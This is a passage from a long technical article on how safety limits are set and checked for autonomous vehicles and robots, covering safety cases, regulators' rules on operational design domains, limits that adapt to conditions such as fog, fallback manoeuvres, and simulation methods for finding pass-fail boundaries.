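The US Department of Defense recommends safety arguments of this kind, which it calls assurance cases, among other methods for autonomous military systems. One reason is that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often inconsistent, incomplete or untestable. The department gives the example of a robot arm that must avoid objects but also grasp a tool.

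It is hard to set a fixed distance limit for a robot arm that hands tools to a mechanic. If the arm must stay 5 centimetres away from every object, it fails as soon as it picks up a wrench. The engineers could exempt the wrench, but then the arm might close on the mechanic's fingers if the mechanic is already holding it. They could add exceptions for hands and for the rack that holds the wrench. Each exception makes sense, but after a dozen it is hard to tell whether an arm that passes every check can safely hand someone a tool.

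Task-based certification moves away from pass-fail checks of individual requirements and towards assessing whether the system can carry out a whole task. A cautious programme for the arm might first certify it to fetch a wrench from a fixed rack with nobody within reach. Handing the wrench to a mechanic would be a separate task that needs its own evidence.

Testers must still set a threshold for doing the task well enough. They can track progress towards it by plotting major failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over months of testing, and use the trend to estimate when the system will be ready. The Department of Defense warns that most of the statistical models behind such curves ignore changes in the environment. For example, a robotic arm that improves steadily in a bright workshop may do much worse on a ship's deck at night.

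### Designing to the test

Supporters of safety cases argue that a sharp line tempts manufacturers to build a system that passes the test and does little more. For example, the EU's requirement to avoid crossing cyclists stops at 15 km/h, so a manufacturer could tune its software for that speed and neglect cyclists who ride at 20 km/h. Volkswagen gave in to a similar temptation with emissions tests. In 2015 it admitted selling diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cut pollution properly only while the test lasted.

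Defenders of sharp lines can reasonably reply that the line can be fixed without making the test predictable. An authority could choose the cyclist's speed at random on the day of the test, anywhere from 5 to 30 km/h, and still fail every car that hits the cyclist. And if a test covers the real danger well, the authority wants manufacturers to design cars to pass it.

Manufacturers can also write a safety case to please the assessor. SACE supplies reusable argument patterns, which help developers remember important claims but also make it easier to fill in the blanks without much thought. Safety cases and tests work better together. Reviewers of a safety case can ask why a car does so well at 15 km/h and whether anyone tried 20, and a surprise test can show whether the answer is true.

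### Biased arguments and uneven verdicts

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they are likely to notice evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. This confirmation bias can have fatal results. The Royal Air Force's fleet of Nimrod surveillance aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005 with advice from an independent company. In September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the work on the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe.

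Supporters reply that a good method forces writers to look for reasons they might be wrong. SACE does this by requiring separate arguments about confidence, and reports from service can expose a false claim even if every reviewer missed it. These are real improvements, but they depend on people who are willing to object, and a weak passage in a safety argument is easier to explain away than a failed braking test. In the Nimrod case, an adviser was available and the fault was still missed.

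In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for vehicles, which would regulate AI through the manufacturer's procedures, without requiring product-specific tests or new approval of each model update. Good procedures make a safe car more likely, but a manufacturer can follow all of them, pass its audits and still release a bad update.

Two assessors may also reach different verdicts on the same argument. Under Regulation 185, this could matter well beyond one country because other countries recognise the approval. GlobalAutoRegs records that in January 2026 Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to authorities that receive an approval from elsewhere, and Britain's representative answered that it applied only to those that grant one. A manufacturer with a weak safety case would therefore have a reason to apply to the most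 lenient authority.

The UN's drafters are trying to reduce such differences with guidance due for adoption in March 2027. The version of 13 November 2026 aims to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to clarify the scope of the GID* describes an addition under which the examples in the guidance are not compulsory and authorities assess each safety case on its own merits. That flexibility is the main attraction of a safety case, but it also lets authorities reach different verdicts, which limits how far the guidance can harmonise their decisions.

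It is uncertain how often assessors would disagree, because Regulation 185 is not yet in force and has produced no approvals to compare. Authorities could find out by giving the same safety case to several independent teams and comparing their verdicts and reasons. Different verdicts would show that the criteria need to be clearer. Teams that reached the same verdict for different reasons might still disagree on the next case.

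Supporters of safety cases point out that agreement matters little if everyone applies a bad criterion. But a bad formula at least has the same error for every manufacturer. Researchers can also find that error by testing the formula against data, as they did with the reaction-time model in UN Regulation 157, whereas an assessor's unstated standard is much harder to check.

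## The case for limits that change with conditions

When someone put a tall cabinet beside the office robot's corner, the developer had to reopen the safety case and lower the speed limit by hand. Many robotics researchers argue that the system should keep recalculating the limit itself from what it can currently sense and do, because a limit fixed in advance is too loose in bad conditions and too tight in good ones.

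Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, propose limits that change with conditions as an alternative to worst-case assumptions. They compare this approach to how people operate dangerous machines. A careful operator watches the situation, thinks about what could go wrong, knows what the machine can still do, and plans accordingly.

### A car in fog

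Suppose that a driverless car must always be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If $D$ is the detection range, $\rho$ the response time and $b$ the braking, the highest safe speed $v$ is the one at which the stopping distance equals $D$:

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} = D, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = -b\rho + \sqrt{b^2\rho^2 + 2bD}.$$

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s², the limit falls as fog shortens the range:

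| Detection range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 150 m | 118 km/h |
| 100 m | 95 km/h |
| 50 m | 65 km/h |
| 25 m | 44 km/h |
| 10 m | 26 km/h |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs 43 metres to stop. On a clear day, when the car can see much farther than that, a fixed limit of 60 km/h would slow it unnecessarily. In fog, when it can see only 25 metres, it could hit a stationary obstacle at about 43 km/h while obeying the same limit.

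The limit also depends on the car's condition. If worn brakes can slow the car at only 3 m/s², the limit at a range of 50 metres drops from 65 to 57 km/h. The formula holds only for a stationary obstacle. On a narrow road, an oncoming car would use up part of the range, so the limit would have to be lower.

### Restricted operating domains

Systems of this kind repeat a cycle many times during a mission:

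1. Monitors measure the surroundings and the health of the system's own parts. They may also use information from other vehicles or roadside equipment.
2. Software estimates the risk in the present situation and what the system can still do safely.
3. It then restricts the speed, the area or the task.
4. The planner works within the restrictions until the next cycle changes them.

A runtime assurance monitor can still enforce the result, but the number it enforces now varies.

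Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, applied the idea to failures inside a car. The car stores a description of its ODD and shrinks it when a part stops working properly. For example, if damage to a sensor shortens its detection range, the car could continue in the part of its ODD where that range is enough. Colwell called this smaller set of conditions a restricted operational domain and built a proof of concept.

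*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (2020) describes how the parts fit together. Health monitors report to a manager program, which works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car is within them, and a supervisor selects the operating mode, such as an emergency manoeuvre. Colwell deferred the question of how to feed the restrictions into the driving software itself. This gap is important because a planner without access to the restrictions could keep choosing speeds that the supervisor has to override.

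In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins point out that Colwell's restrictions respond only to changes in the vehicle. Osborne and Hawkins add restrictions for changes in the surroundings and for combinations of the two. For an office delivery robot, they tested several sensors on a cardboard box, a five-castor chair and a transparent container, and no single sensor detected all three in every kind of light. In one example, the lamps fail and the light falls to 11 lux or less, which is dimmer than a typical living room. The robot can continue with restrictions if its infrared camera works, but it is effectively blind if the camera fails as well.

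*Adaptive Operational Design Domain*, a two-page proposal by Mut, Sauter and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, describes a similar scheme for a car with weakened brakes. The car could lower its top speed or keep larger gaps instead of stopping. It may still have to stop if its software can't find a safe set of values in time. The paper contains no test results.

Engineers can also prepare the restrictions in advance. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing an ODD into many small ones, which they call µ-ODDs. One might cover long stretches of dry road at 50 km/h, and another icy roads, where the car drives more slowly and carefully. This is less flexible than continuous adjustment, but testers can examine each µ-ODD separately.

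### Dynamic risk assessment

Stopping distance deals with one hazard at a time. Dynamic risk assessment estimates the overall chance of harm while the system is running, and updates the estimate as conditions change.

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, base their method on bow-tie diagrams, which safety engineers usually draw during design. On the left are threats, such as an obstacle in the road. In the middle is the loss of control that a threat may cause, and on the right are the consequences, such as a collision. Between them are barriers that can stop the chain of events. For a single chain, the rate of the consequence is

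$$R_c(s) = R_t(s)\prod_i p_i(s)$$

where $R_t$ is the rate of the threat and $p_i$ is the probability that barrier $i$ fails. Both depend on the state $s$, which consists of the current faults, the environmental conditions and the outputs of the monitors. In the driving example, emergency braking becomes less likely to work as rain increases, and it doesn't work at all if the radar has failed.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car encounters one obstacle an hour. In clear weather, the driving software fails to avoid 1 obstacle in 100, and emergency braking fails in 1 in 100 of those cases. The car would then have one collision per 10,000 hours. If heavy rain raises the failure probabilities to 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, it would have one per 50 hours. Developers set a maximum acceptable rate for each class of severity. That maximum stays the same in the rain, but the car's collision rate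 rises from below it to above it.

In 600 runs in a driving simulator, Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between estimated risk and actual collisions. Each calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors, which is fast enough for a moving car. The correlation is good evidence that the method can rank situations by danger. Setting a limit also requires the estimated collision rate itself to be about right, which is harder to establish.

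Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the barriers fail independently in a given state. Suppose that the driving software and the emergency brake share a camera, and no monitor detects dirt on its lens. If the brake then fails in half the cases where the software fails, the car has a collision every 20 hours in heavy rain instead of every 50.

Other methods estimate the risk differently. *LADRI* (2024) predicts it with machine learning, unlike the earlier framework SINADRA, which uses a Bayesian network (a model of how several uncertain quantities affect one another). Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, also use a Bayesian network, in a case study of object detection during automated valet parking. They combine current environmental conditions with the uncertainty in the data and the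 detection model to estimate both the expected performance and its uncertainty. A car could then slow down when the expected performance is poor or the estimate is unreliable.

None of these methods determines where the limit should be. Schneider and colleagues list two unsolved problems: identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into a criterion that separates safe from unsafe.

### Recognising the edge

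A system can respond to the edge of its ODD only if it can detect it. Many ODDs contain terms such as "heavy rain", which have no sharp boundary. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) warns against such "fuzzy" boundaries because testers need measurable limits to determine how much of the ODD they have covered.

A developer could define heavy rain as more than 8 millimetres an hour, but a car may have no reliable way to measure rainfall where it is, and the spray behind a lorry can blind a camera after the rain has stopped. Osborne and Hawkins therefore recommend monitoring the effect that matters, such as a blocked sensor or a slippery surface, instead of its cause.

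Components that learn from data have a further boundary, set by their training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which applies such monitors to vision-based aircraft landing, notes that this boundary doesn't always match the system's ODD. If an ODD allows landings in daylight with good visibility, and the vision system's training images all show dry runways, a wet runway shining in the sun would be inside the ODD but unfamiliar to the vision system.

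Even when a condition is well defined, it may be unclear whether it holds at a given moment. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that a system may be unable to tell whether it is in "rain" or "night", and that its estimates should reflect this uncertainty. The simplest way to allow for uncertainty is to leave a margin. If the car in fog estimates its range at 50 metres but may be wrong by 10, it should plan for 40, which lowers its speed limit from 65 to 58 km/h.

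Margins don't prevent flicker, in which a system keeps switching between two modes because a measurement hovers around a threshold. In Osborne and Hawkins's example, fast-moving clouds push the light level back and forth across 11 lux, so the robot would slow down and speed up with each cloud. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for a vehicle whose ODD ends at a humidity of 90 per cent or a network delay of 250 milliseconds.

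The usual remedy is hysteresis, which uses separate thresholds for entering and leaving a mode. The robot might enter its restricted mode at 11 lux and leave it only when the light has stayed above 15 lux for 30 seconds. If successive readings are 12, 10, 12, 10, 13 and 16 lux, a single threshold of 11 lux makes the robot switch four times. With hysteresis, it switches at the first reading of 10 and switches back only if the light stays at 16 for 30 seconds. The drawback is that the robot moves slowly at 13 lux, when it could safely go faster. The waiting time should apply only to the return to normal, because a delay before slowing down would leave the robot moving too fast in the dark.

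*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what engineers should specify for each condition that a system monitors. For the car in fog, the entries might be as follows:

- **Assumption:** the car can detect an obstacle at least 50 metres away.
- **Signal:** an estimate of the detection range, updated ten times a second.
- **Decision rule:** the assumption fails when the estimate, minus its margin, is below 50 metres.
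- **Response and deadline:** the car starts to slow down within half a second.
- **Authority:** the car's own software confirms that the range has recovered, or a remote operator does so if the car has stopped.

Frequent replanning or repeated interventions by a safety filter can indicate that the safety margin is slowly shrinking, even though no single event counts as a failure.

### The EU rules on reaching the boundary

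Vehicles in an open environment will inevitably leave their ODD, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (Annex II, section 3), the manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries and the vehicle must recognise them. The conditions it must be able to recognise include rain and snow, fog and mist, time of day, light intensity, road and lane markings, road category and, where applicable, geographical area. The vehicle must detect when a condition no longer holds and respond, and it must also be able to anticipate an exit from the ODD.

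The car in the fog example has to slow down before conditions change. Suppose it is travelling at 95 km/h with a range of 100 metres when it reaches a fog bank that cuts the range to 25 metres. It needs 81 metres to slow to the new limit of 44 km/h, so it has to start slowing that far before the fog. If it starts later, it will enter the fog unable to stop within the distance it can see. The regulation doesn't specify how far ahead the vehicle must anticipate an exit.

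At the boundary, the vehicle must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a minimal risk condition. It must also warn the operator, if there is one. Section 5 sets out requirements for the manoeuvre:

- The vehicle aims to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s², though it may brake harder after a severe failure.
- It comes to a full standstill "in the safest possible place", taking into account traffic and road infrastructure.
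- It signals its intention to its occupants and other road users.
- It may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 26 seconds to reach a lay-by 400 metres ahead and stop there safely, so it would have to predict at least that early that it will leave its operating limits.

The regulation also allows temporary restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed, in response to weather, failures or an approaching ODD boundary. A manufacturer can therefore build a car that lowers its maximum speed as fog thickens and stops when the fog exceeds the ODD's fixed limit.

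In March 2026 the European Commission added a tolerance for false exits during valet parking. A car that appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a temporary positioning error, may continue without going into a minimal risk condition if it confirms that it is still inside. Valet parking has a maximum speed of 30 km/h, which reduces the danger of waiting for confirmation. The same tolerance on a motorway would be much riskier, because a car at 120 km/h travels 100 metres in three seconds.

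The pending UN rules leave a related gap. An April 2026 note from SAE, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, said the draft did not require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe stopping place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place.

### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping removes the danger from a vehicle's own movement but may create other dangers. Brettin and colleagues describe earlier simulations in which a remotely driven car loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Under the assumptions in that study, the risk of a rear-end collision made this manoeuvre unsafe. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues showing that both the stopping strategy and the timing of the manoeuvre affect safety after a fault.

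The best fallback also depends on the machine and its surroundings:

| System | Effect of stopping where it is | Safer fallback, if available | What it must keep in reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a tunnel | Other vehicles may hit it, and it may block an escape route in a fire | Drive slowly to a lay-by or out of the tunnel | Enough sensing, steering and braking to continue slowly |
| Drone over a crowd | It falls if the motors stop, and hovering uses up the battery | Fly to clear ground and land | Battery charge and motor power |
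| Underwater vehicle beneath ice | It endangers nobody nearby, but cannot surface and may be lost | Return to open water | Energy and an accurate position estimate |

The reserve can set a limit that changes with conditions. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s and the nearest clear ground is 600 metres away. It needs 60 seconds of battery to get there in still air, but 100 seconds against a 4 m/s headwind. If the wind rises, the drone must stay closer to clear ground or turn back earlier. A similar calculation is needed before an underwater vehicle goes under the ice, because the route back may be as long as the route in.

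A system can choose between several fallbacks. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) describes a car with five modes: normal driving, detour, comfort stop, safe stop and emergency stop. The car moves to a more restrictive mode according to which functions still work, how comfortable the ride would be and how many further faults it could tolerate.

Brettin and colleagues would set the limit according to the available fallback. In their example, a driverless car reaches a construction site outside its ODD, and a remote operator drives it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can't control the car, and its own software wasn't designed for the site. They propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on board can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection. This principle is sound, but it would prevent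 remote operators from helping in some situations that the car can't handle, because the dedicated system must also cope with the situation well enough to stop safely.

### Checking a limit that moves

Critics object that limits are harder to verify when they change with conditions. Testers can check a single speed limit fairly easily, but a system that monitors several conditions may need different restrictions for each combination of them. It must also switch safely from one set of restrictions to another.

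Supporters reply that engineers can verify the rule instead of every value it produces. In the fog example, a single proof shows that the car can stop within its detection range, whatever that range is, as long as the inputs are correct. That works for simple formulas. For more complex controllers, *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) presents SAVE, a method that adapts the controller to the situation and verifies it during operation. In preliminary results, SAVE outperformed controllers that don't adapt. However, Leahy and colleagues point out that when a system updates its own verification, engineers have another program to verify.

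A limit that changes with conditions can also change too late. In *Allostatic Control Systems*, Nguy (2026) simulated software that adjusted a decision threshold as its environment changed. One version waited for enough evidence from past outcomes before adjusting the threshold. Its decisions cost 1.51 per cent more than those of an otherwise identical version without the waiting rule, because its corrections often took effect after the environment had changed again. The simulation used an artificial decision problem and did not test safety, but the same kind of delay could affect a vehicle. If the car averaged its detection range over ten seconds, it would travel more than 260 metres at 95 km/h before the average fully reflected the fog.

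The more serious objection is that a system that estimates its conditions wrongly will also set the wrong limit. A fixed limit of 30 km/h still protects people to some extent when the sensors are wrong, but a car that calculates its own limit may drive at 95 km/h in thick fog if it misclassifies the air as clear. Leahy and colleagues add that engineers still need methods to distinguish a system that has left its operating envelope from one whose model of the envelope is wrong.

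Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed maximum that no calculation may exceed, but a maximum low enough for thick fog would remove most of the benefit of a moving limit. They can also check the estimate against independent evidence. Suppose a car's map shows a road sign 80 metres ahead, but the camera doesn't detect the sign until it is 40 metres away. That is good reason to set the assumed range to no more than 40 metres, even if the fog sensor reports clear air. This check isn't possible on a road without known landmarks, so the car should use a shorter range there and slow down.

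## Whether a sharp boundary exists to be found

Safety limits, whether fixed or adjustable, depend on a sharp boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. A car that slows down in fog, for example, still relies on a definite speed above which it cannot stop in time. Engineers can calculate that speed for a car braking in front of a wall, but nobody has a formula for a whole vehicle whose software plans routes, estimates its position and decides when to turn back. Testers therefore have to run the vehicle under many conditions and look for where the outcome changes.

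The underwater vehicle hit an obstacle at 0.80 on the map and avoided it at 0.79, which suggests that sharp boundaries exist. But the methods that first found them assumed that a repeated run would give the same result. When researchers added ocean currents and navigation errors to the simulations, the boundaries became much less clear.

### How the search works

A simulated mission can last several hours, and some vehicle software can't run faster than real time, so testers have to choose their runs carefully. Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, describes a way to choose each batch of tests from the results so far. It forms part of the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), software for planning trials of underwater vehicles at US Navy test sites. The search goes as follows:

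1. Engineers choose which conditions to vary, such as the position of an obstacle, and a range for each. They also choose how to score a run.
2. They simulate an initial batch of scenarios from across the whole test space, which contains every combination of those conditions. RAPT picks this batch at random. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a similar loop for cars, but uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and takes one value from each slice. The initial batch has to grow with the number of conditions.
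3. They fit a surrogate model, a cheap approximation that predicts the score of a scenario without simulating it.
4. A program uses the model to rank untested scenarios by how much a run is likely to reveal, and simulates the ones at the top.
5. It adds the results to the data, refits the model and repeats until the budget runs out.

The ranking in step 4 favours scenarios where the outcome seems to change quickly and where there are few tests so far. One of Mullins's versions uses the formula

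$$M(x) = \sigma_K(x)^{g}\; d_K(x)^{v}$$

where $\sigma_K$ measures how much the scores of the nearest tested scenarios vary, $d_K$ is the average distance to them, and $g$ and $v$ set the balance between the two. Suppose that two candidates both have three passes and two failures among their nearest neighbours, but one is five times as far from those neighbours. With $g = v = 1$, it scores five times as high, because less is known about its surroundings. A candidate whose neighbours all passed scores zero. This saves many pointless runs, but the search can also overlook a small pocket of failures if the initial batch misses it.

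Mullins tested the search on artificial functions with known boundaries. When two conditions varied, the search converged on the boundary in fewer than 1,000 runs. With three, it needed more than 10,000 runs to cover 90 per cent of the boundary, and the other methods had covered only about half as much by then. Adaptive sampling therefore reduces the number of extra runs needed for each additional condition but doesn't eliminate them.

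### Extracting a boundary from the results

A second program has to work out where the boundary lies from the large set of scored runs that the search produces. It begins by sorting the runs into groups with similar outcomes. This is easy with pass-fail scores, because mission success and safety success can combine in only four ways. For continuous scores such as distances, RAPT uses mean-shift clustering, which moves each point step by step towards the densest concentration of points nearby. Points that end up in the same place form a group, so engineers don't have to choose the number of groups beforehand.

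Runs with the same outcome may come from different parts of the test space. For example, a vehicle might collide both when an obstacle is far to the north and when it is far to the south. The program therefore splits each group into connected regions, then matches each run with the nearest run in a different group. If the two runs are close enough, they form a boundary pair, and the boundary lies somewhere between them.

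Such pairs can show engineers why the outcome changed. In one pair, the vehicle had to surface in a certain area during a time window to transmit data, and a barrier blocked its route to a survey area. The vehicle failed the mission with the longer window, but the shorter one made it give up on the barrier sooner, which saved enough fuel to complete the mission. A tester who expected a tighter schedule to make the mission harder might never have tried the shorter window.

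However, finding boundary pairs doesn't prove that the boundary is sharp. Because tests are sparse when many conditions vary, Mullins replaced the fixed distance limit with a relative one, keeping the closest 20 per cent of the pairs. A rule like this returns boundary pairs whenever the tests produce at least two kinds of outcome, even if the change between them is gradual.

### When the line becomes a band

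Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios of the underwater survey and ran each one ten times to find out how random disturbances affect a boundary. They varied five conditions: the start time, which determines the tide, and the latitude and longitude of an obstacle and of a no-go area. They made the survey areas small to increase the difficulty. The vehicle's software did not account for navigation drift when it planned a route.

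Repeated runs of the same scenario usually followed similar paths, but the vehicle's closest distance to the no-go area varied around its average in roughly a bell curve. The probability of a safe run therefore changed gradually as the no-go area moved north. Suppose, as an invented example, that the standard deviation is 20 metres. If the vehicle clears the area by 5 metres on average, it stays out in 60 per cent of runs. That rises to 84 per cent with an average clearance of 20 metres and 99 per cent with 47 metres.

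This example still has an exact line at 47 metres if 99 per cent of runs must be safe, but the line moves to 62 metres if the requirement is 99.9 per cent. People choose which point to use on a curve determined by the vehicle and the water. Ten runs per scenario are also too few to locate the 99 per cent line, because a scenario with a 90 per cent chance of success will pass all ten about a third of the time.

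Mullins and colleagues then raised the drift of the navigation system from 0 to 0.3 and finally to 1 metre per second. At 1 metre per second, an error that built up in one direction would reach 600 metres in ten minutes. With no drift, the boundary pairs formed clear lines on a map of the test space. The lines became broader and more scattered as the drift increased, until the program classified the entire test space as boundary. The vehicle first began to miss its waypoints, then hit obstacles and entered no-go areas more often.

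Wide boundaries also make the search less efficient. To measure this, the researchers built artificial functions that imitated the vehicle simulation, with a boundary of adjustable width. At the centre of the boundary, a run had an even chance of landing in the wrong group, and the chance fell with distance. They increased the standard deviation of the boundary's width from 0 to 0.4 and compared adaptive sampling with a Sobol design, which spreads tests evenly. Adaptive sampling found the boundary more precisely at low values, but lost its advantage at 0.35.

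The loss comes from the ranking formula, which favours places where neighbouring scenarios have different outcomes. When every outcome is partly random, neighbours differ everywhere, and only the distance to earlier tests still distinguishes one candidate from another. The program therefore spreads its tests evenly, as a Sobol design does from the start. The 0.35 figure applies to the artificial functions and is not a limit for real vehicles, though the explanation should apply more widely.

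Failures unrelated to the conditions being varied are even harder for the search to handle. Mullins made the artificial function return wrong results at random anywhere in the test space. The adaptive search became much worse as the rate of these errors rose from 0 to 10 per cent, because a single odd result among many passes looks like a boundary, but the search still did better than evenly spread tests. A system with many such failures has no safe side that testers can find by varying the conditions they chose.

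### Distances instead of verdicts

Boundaries based on continuous measurements were much more stable than those based on pass-fail scores. When Mullins and colleagues grouped the same kind of runs by their distances from the waypoint and the recovery point, the boundaries did not move, even at a drift of 1 metre per second, when the vehicle consistently missed its target. They also trained a simple classifier to separate the runs on either side of each boundary. Its error stayed constant for the distance-based boundaries but grew for the pass-fail boundaries until the classifier did no better than chance.

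When a vehicle passes close to a no-go area, a little drift can flip its pass-fail score even though its route has hardly changed. The score can also miss a real change. Suppose a vehicle has to come within 15 metres of a waypoint, but drift makes it miss by about 100 metres. If an obstacle moves slightly, the vehicle turns back while still 600 metres from the waypoint. Both runs fail, so the score shows no boundary between them. The distances do show one, because the decision to turn back changes the distance far more than drift does.

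One of the 40,000 scenarios shows this effect. According to Mullins, the vehicle had an even chance of returning safely or hitting an obstacle on the way back, depending on whether it estimated that it had enough fuel to continue. The decision depended on the tide, which peaked between two and three in the morning. The mission score varied less in this scenario than in many others, so a search based on that score could have missed it. The vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply because it sometimes turned back early.

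This is good evidence that continuous measurements reveal where a vehicle's decisions change, but weaker evidence that they reveal where the vehicle stops being safe. Drift can make both continuing and turning back dangerous without moving the boundary between them. Testers therefore still need a threshold to decide pass or fail, but they should also keep a record of the distances.

Testers also have to choose what to measure. The underwater mission has 66 detailed measurements, and searching on all of them at once would spread the tests too thinly. Mullins and colleagues leave the choice to experts on the system. Choosing only safety measurements is risky because, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out, a car can satisfy many safety requirements by not moving forward. A tester who measured only the distance to other vehicles would place a car that never leaves its parking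 space well inside the safe region.

### Pass, fail and uncertain

When a boundary is unclear, a test method can use a third class instead of forcing every condition into pass or fail. *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tu, Suo and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called GUARD that sorts driving conditions into pass, fail and uncertain. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a standard deviation for every untested condition. The standard deviation is small near existing tests and grows with distance from them.

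Let $\mu(x)$ be the estimated safety measurement under conditions $x$, $\sigma(x)$ its standard deviation and $\gamma$ the threshold for passing. The probability of a pass is then

$$P(\text{pass at } x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \gamma}{\sigma(x)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. GUARD calls a condition a pass if this probability is at least $\alpha$, a level of confidence that the tester chooses, and a fail if the probability of failing is at least $\alpha$. Everything else is uncertain. To choose the next test, it looks for the largest value of

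$$\beta\,\sigma(x) - |\mu(x) - \gamma|,$$

which is high where the model is unsure or where the estimate is close to the threshold. The constant $\beta$ balances the two.

Suppose another car cuts in ahead of an automated one, and only the initial gap between them varies, from 10 to 20 metres. The automated car passes the test if it always stays at least 1 metre away. In the first two simulations, the closest distance between the cars is 0.2 metres when the initial gap is 10 metres and 2.2 metres when it is 20, so the margins over the threshold are −0.8 and +1.2 metres.

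The Gaussian process also needs a rule for how similar the results of two tests should be. Here the similarity between gaps $x$ and $x'$ is $e^{-(x-x')^2/50}$, so tests a metre apart should give nearly the same result, while the results of tests 10 metres apart are only weakly correlated. Before any tests, the expected margin is 0, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. After the two simulations, the estimated margin at a gap of 15 metres is 0.21 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.59 metres. The probability of a pass is therefore $\Phi(0.21/0.59)$, or 64 per cent. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, the verdict at 15 metres is uncertain.

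With $\beta = 0.5$, the best place for the next test, to the nearest metre, is a gap of 14 metres. Suppose that the car comes within 0.7 metres there, a margin of −0.3. The verdicts change as follows:

| Gap | Chance of a pass after two tests | Verdict | Chance of a pass after three tests | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 6% | Fail | Under 1% | Fail |
| 13 m | 25% | Fail | Under 1% | Fail |
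| 14 m | 46% | Uncertain | 0% (tested) | Fail |
| 15 m | 64% | Uncertain | 33% | Uncertain |
| 16 m | 81% | Pass | 97% | Pass |
| 18 m | Over 99% | Pass | Over 99% | Pass |

One well-placed test shrinks the uncertain region from about 2 metres to less than half a metre. If a stricter tester had set $\alpha$ to 0.95, the 16-metre gap would have been uncertain after two tests and a pass only after three.

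Tu and colleagues tested GUARD on ten kinds of driving scenario, such as cut-ins and motorway merges, varying five conditions in each. They allowed 1,000 tests per scenario and set $\alpha$ to 0.7. For comparison, they ran several methods that divide the test space into boxes and assume that every point in a box has the same outcome. One of these, HiddenGems, by Petrov, Fang and colleagues (2022), chooses its tests adaptively, as GUARD does.

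| Method | Conditions with a definite verdict | Failing conditions identified | "Pass" verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD | 94% | 59% | 6% |
| HiddenGems | 73% | 15% | 16% |
| Random selection from a grid | 88% | 25% | 19% |

The comparison puts HiddenGems at a disadvantage. Its developers used a grid of 33 by 33 boxes for two conditions, but the same resolution for five conditions would need 39 million boxes. Tu and colleagues therefore used six divisions per condition, or 7,776 boxes. The box-based methods did well with one or two conditions, so the results mainly show how quickly boxes become impractical as the number of conditions grows.

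GUARD is clearly better than the alternatives here, but about one in 17 of its "pass" verdicts was wrong, and it missed two-fifths of the failing conditions. It is useful for deciding where to test next but far too unreliable for approving a car. A higher $\alpha$ would make the verdicts more cautious but leave more conditions uncertain.

The experiment also doesn't show how GUARD performs on a band like the one in the underwater study. To save computing time, the researchers simulated a fine grid of conditions beforehand and interpolated between the results, which gave every condition a single fixed outcome. More tests can reduce only the uncertainty that comes from having too few, so they can't shrink a band that exists because the same test ends differently each time. Interpolation also smooths out sudden jumps, which favours a method that assumes smoothness. The underwater vehicle's sudden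 change of route between 0.79 and 0.80 would be a harder case for GUARD.

GUARD can still help testers compare two versions of the same software. When Tu and colleagues made a motion planner more aggressive, the share of conditions classed as failures rose from 18.5 to 24 per cent. The method also identified conditions in which only the new version failed, including one in which an automated truck changed lanes into merging traffic and crashed. Testers don't need an exact boundary to find those conditions, because they can rerun both versions and see the difference.

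### Boundaries of learned driving systems

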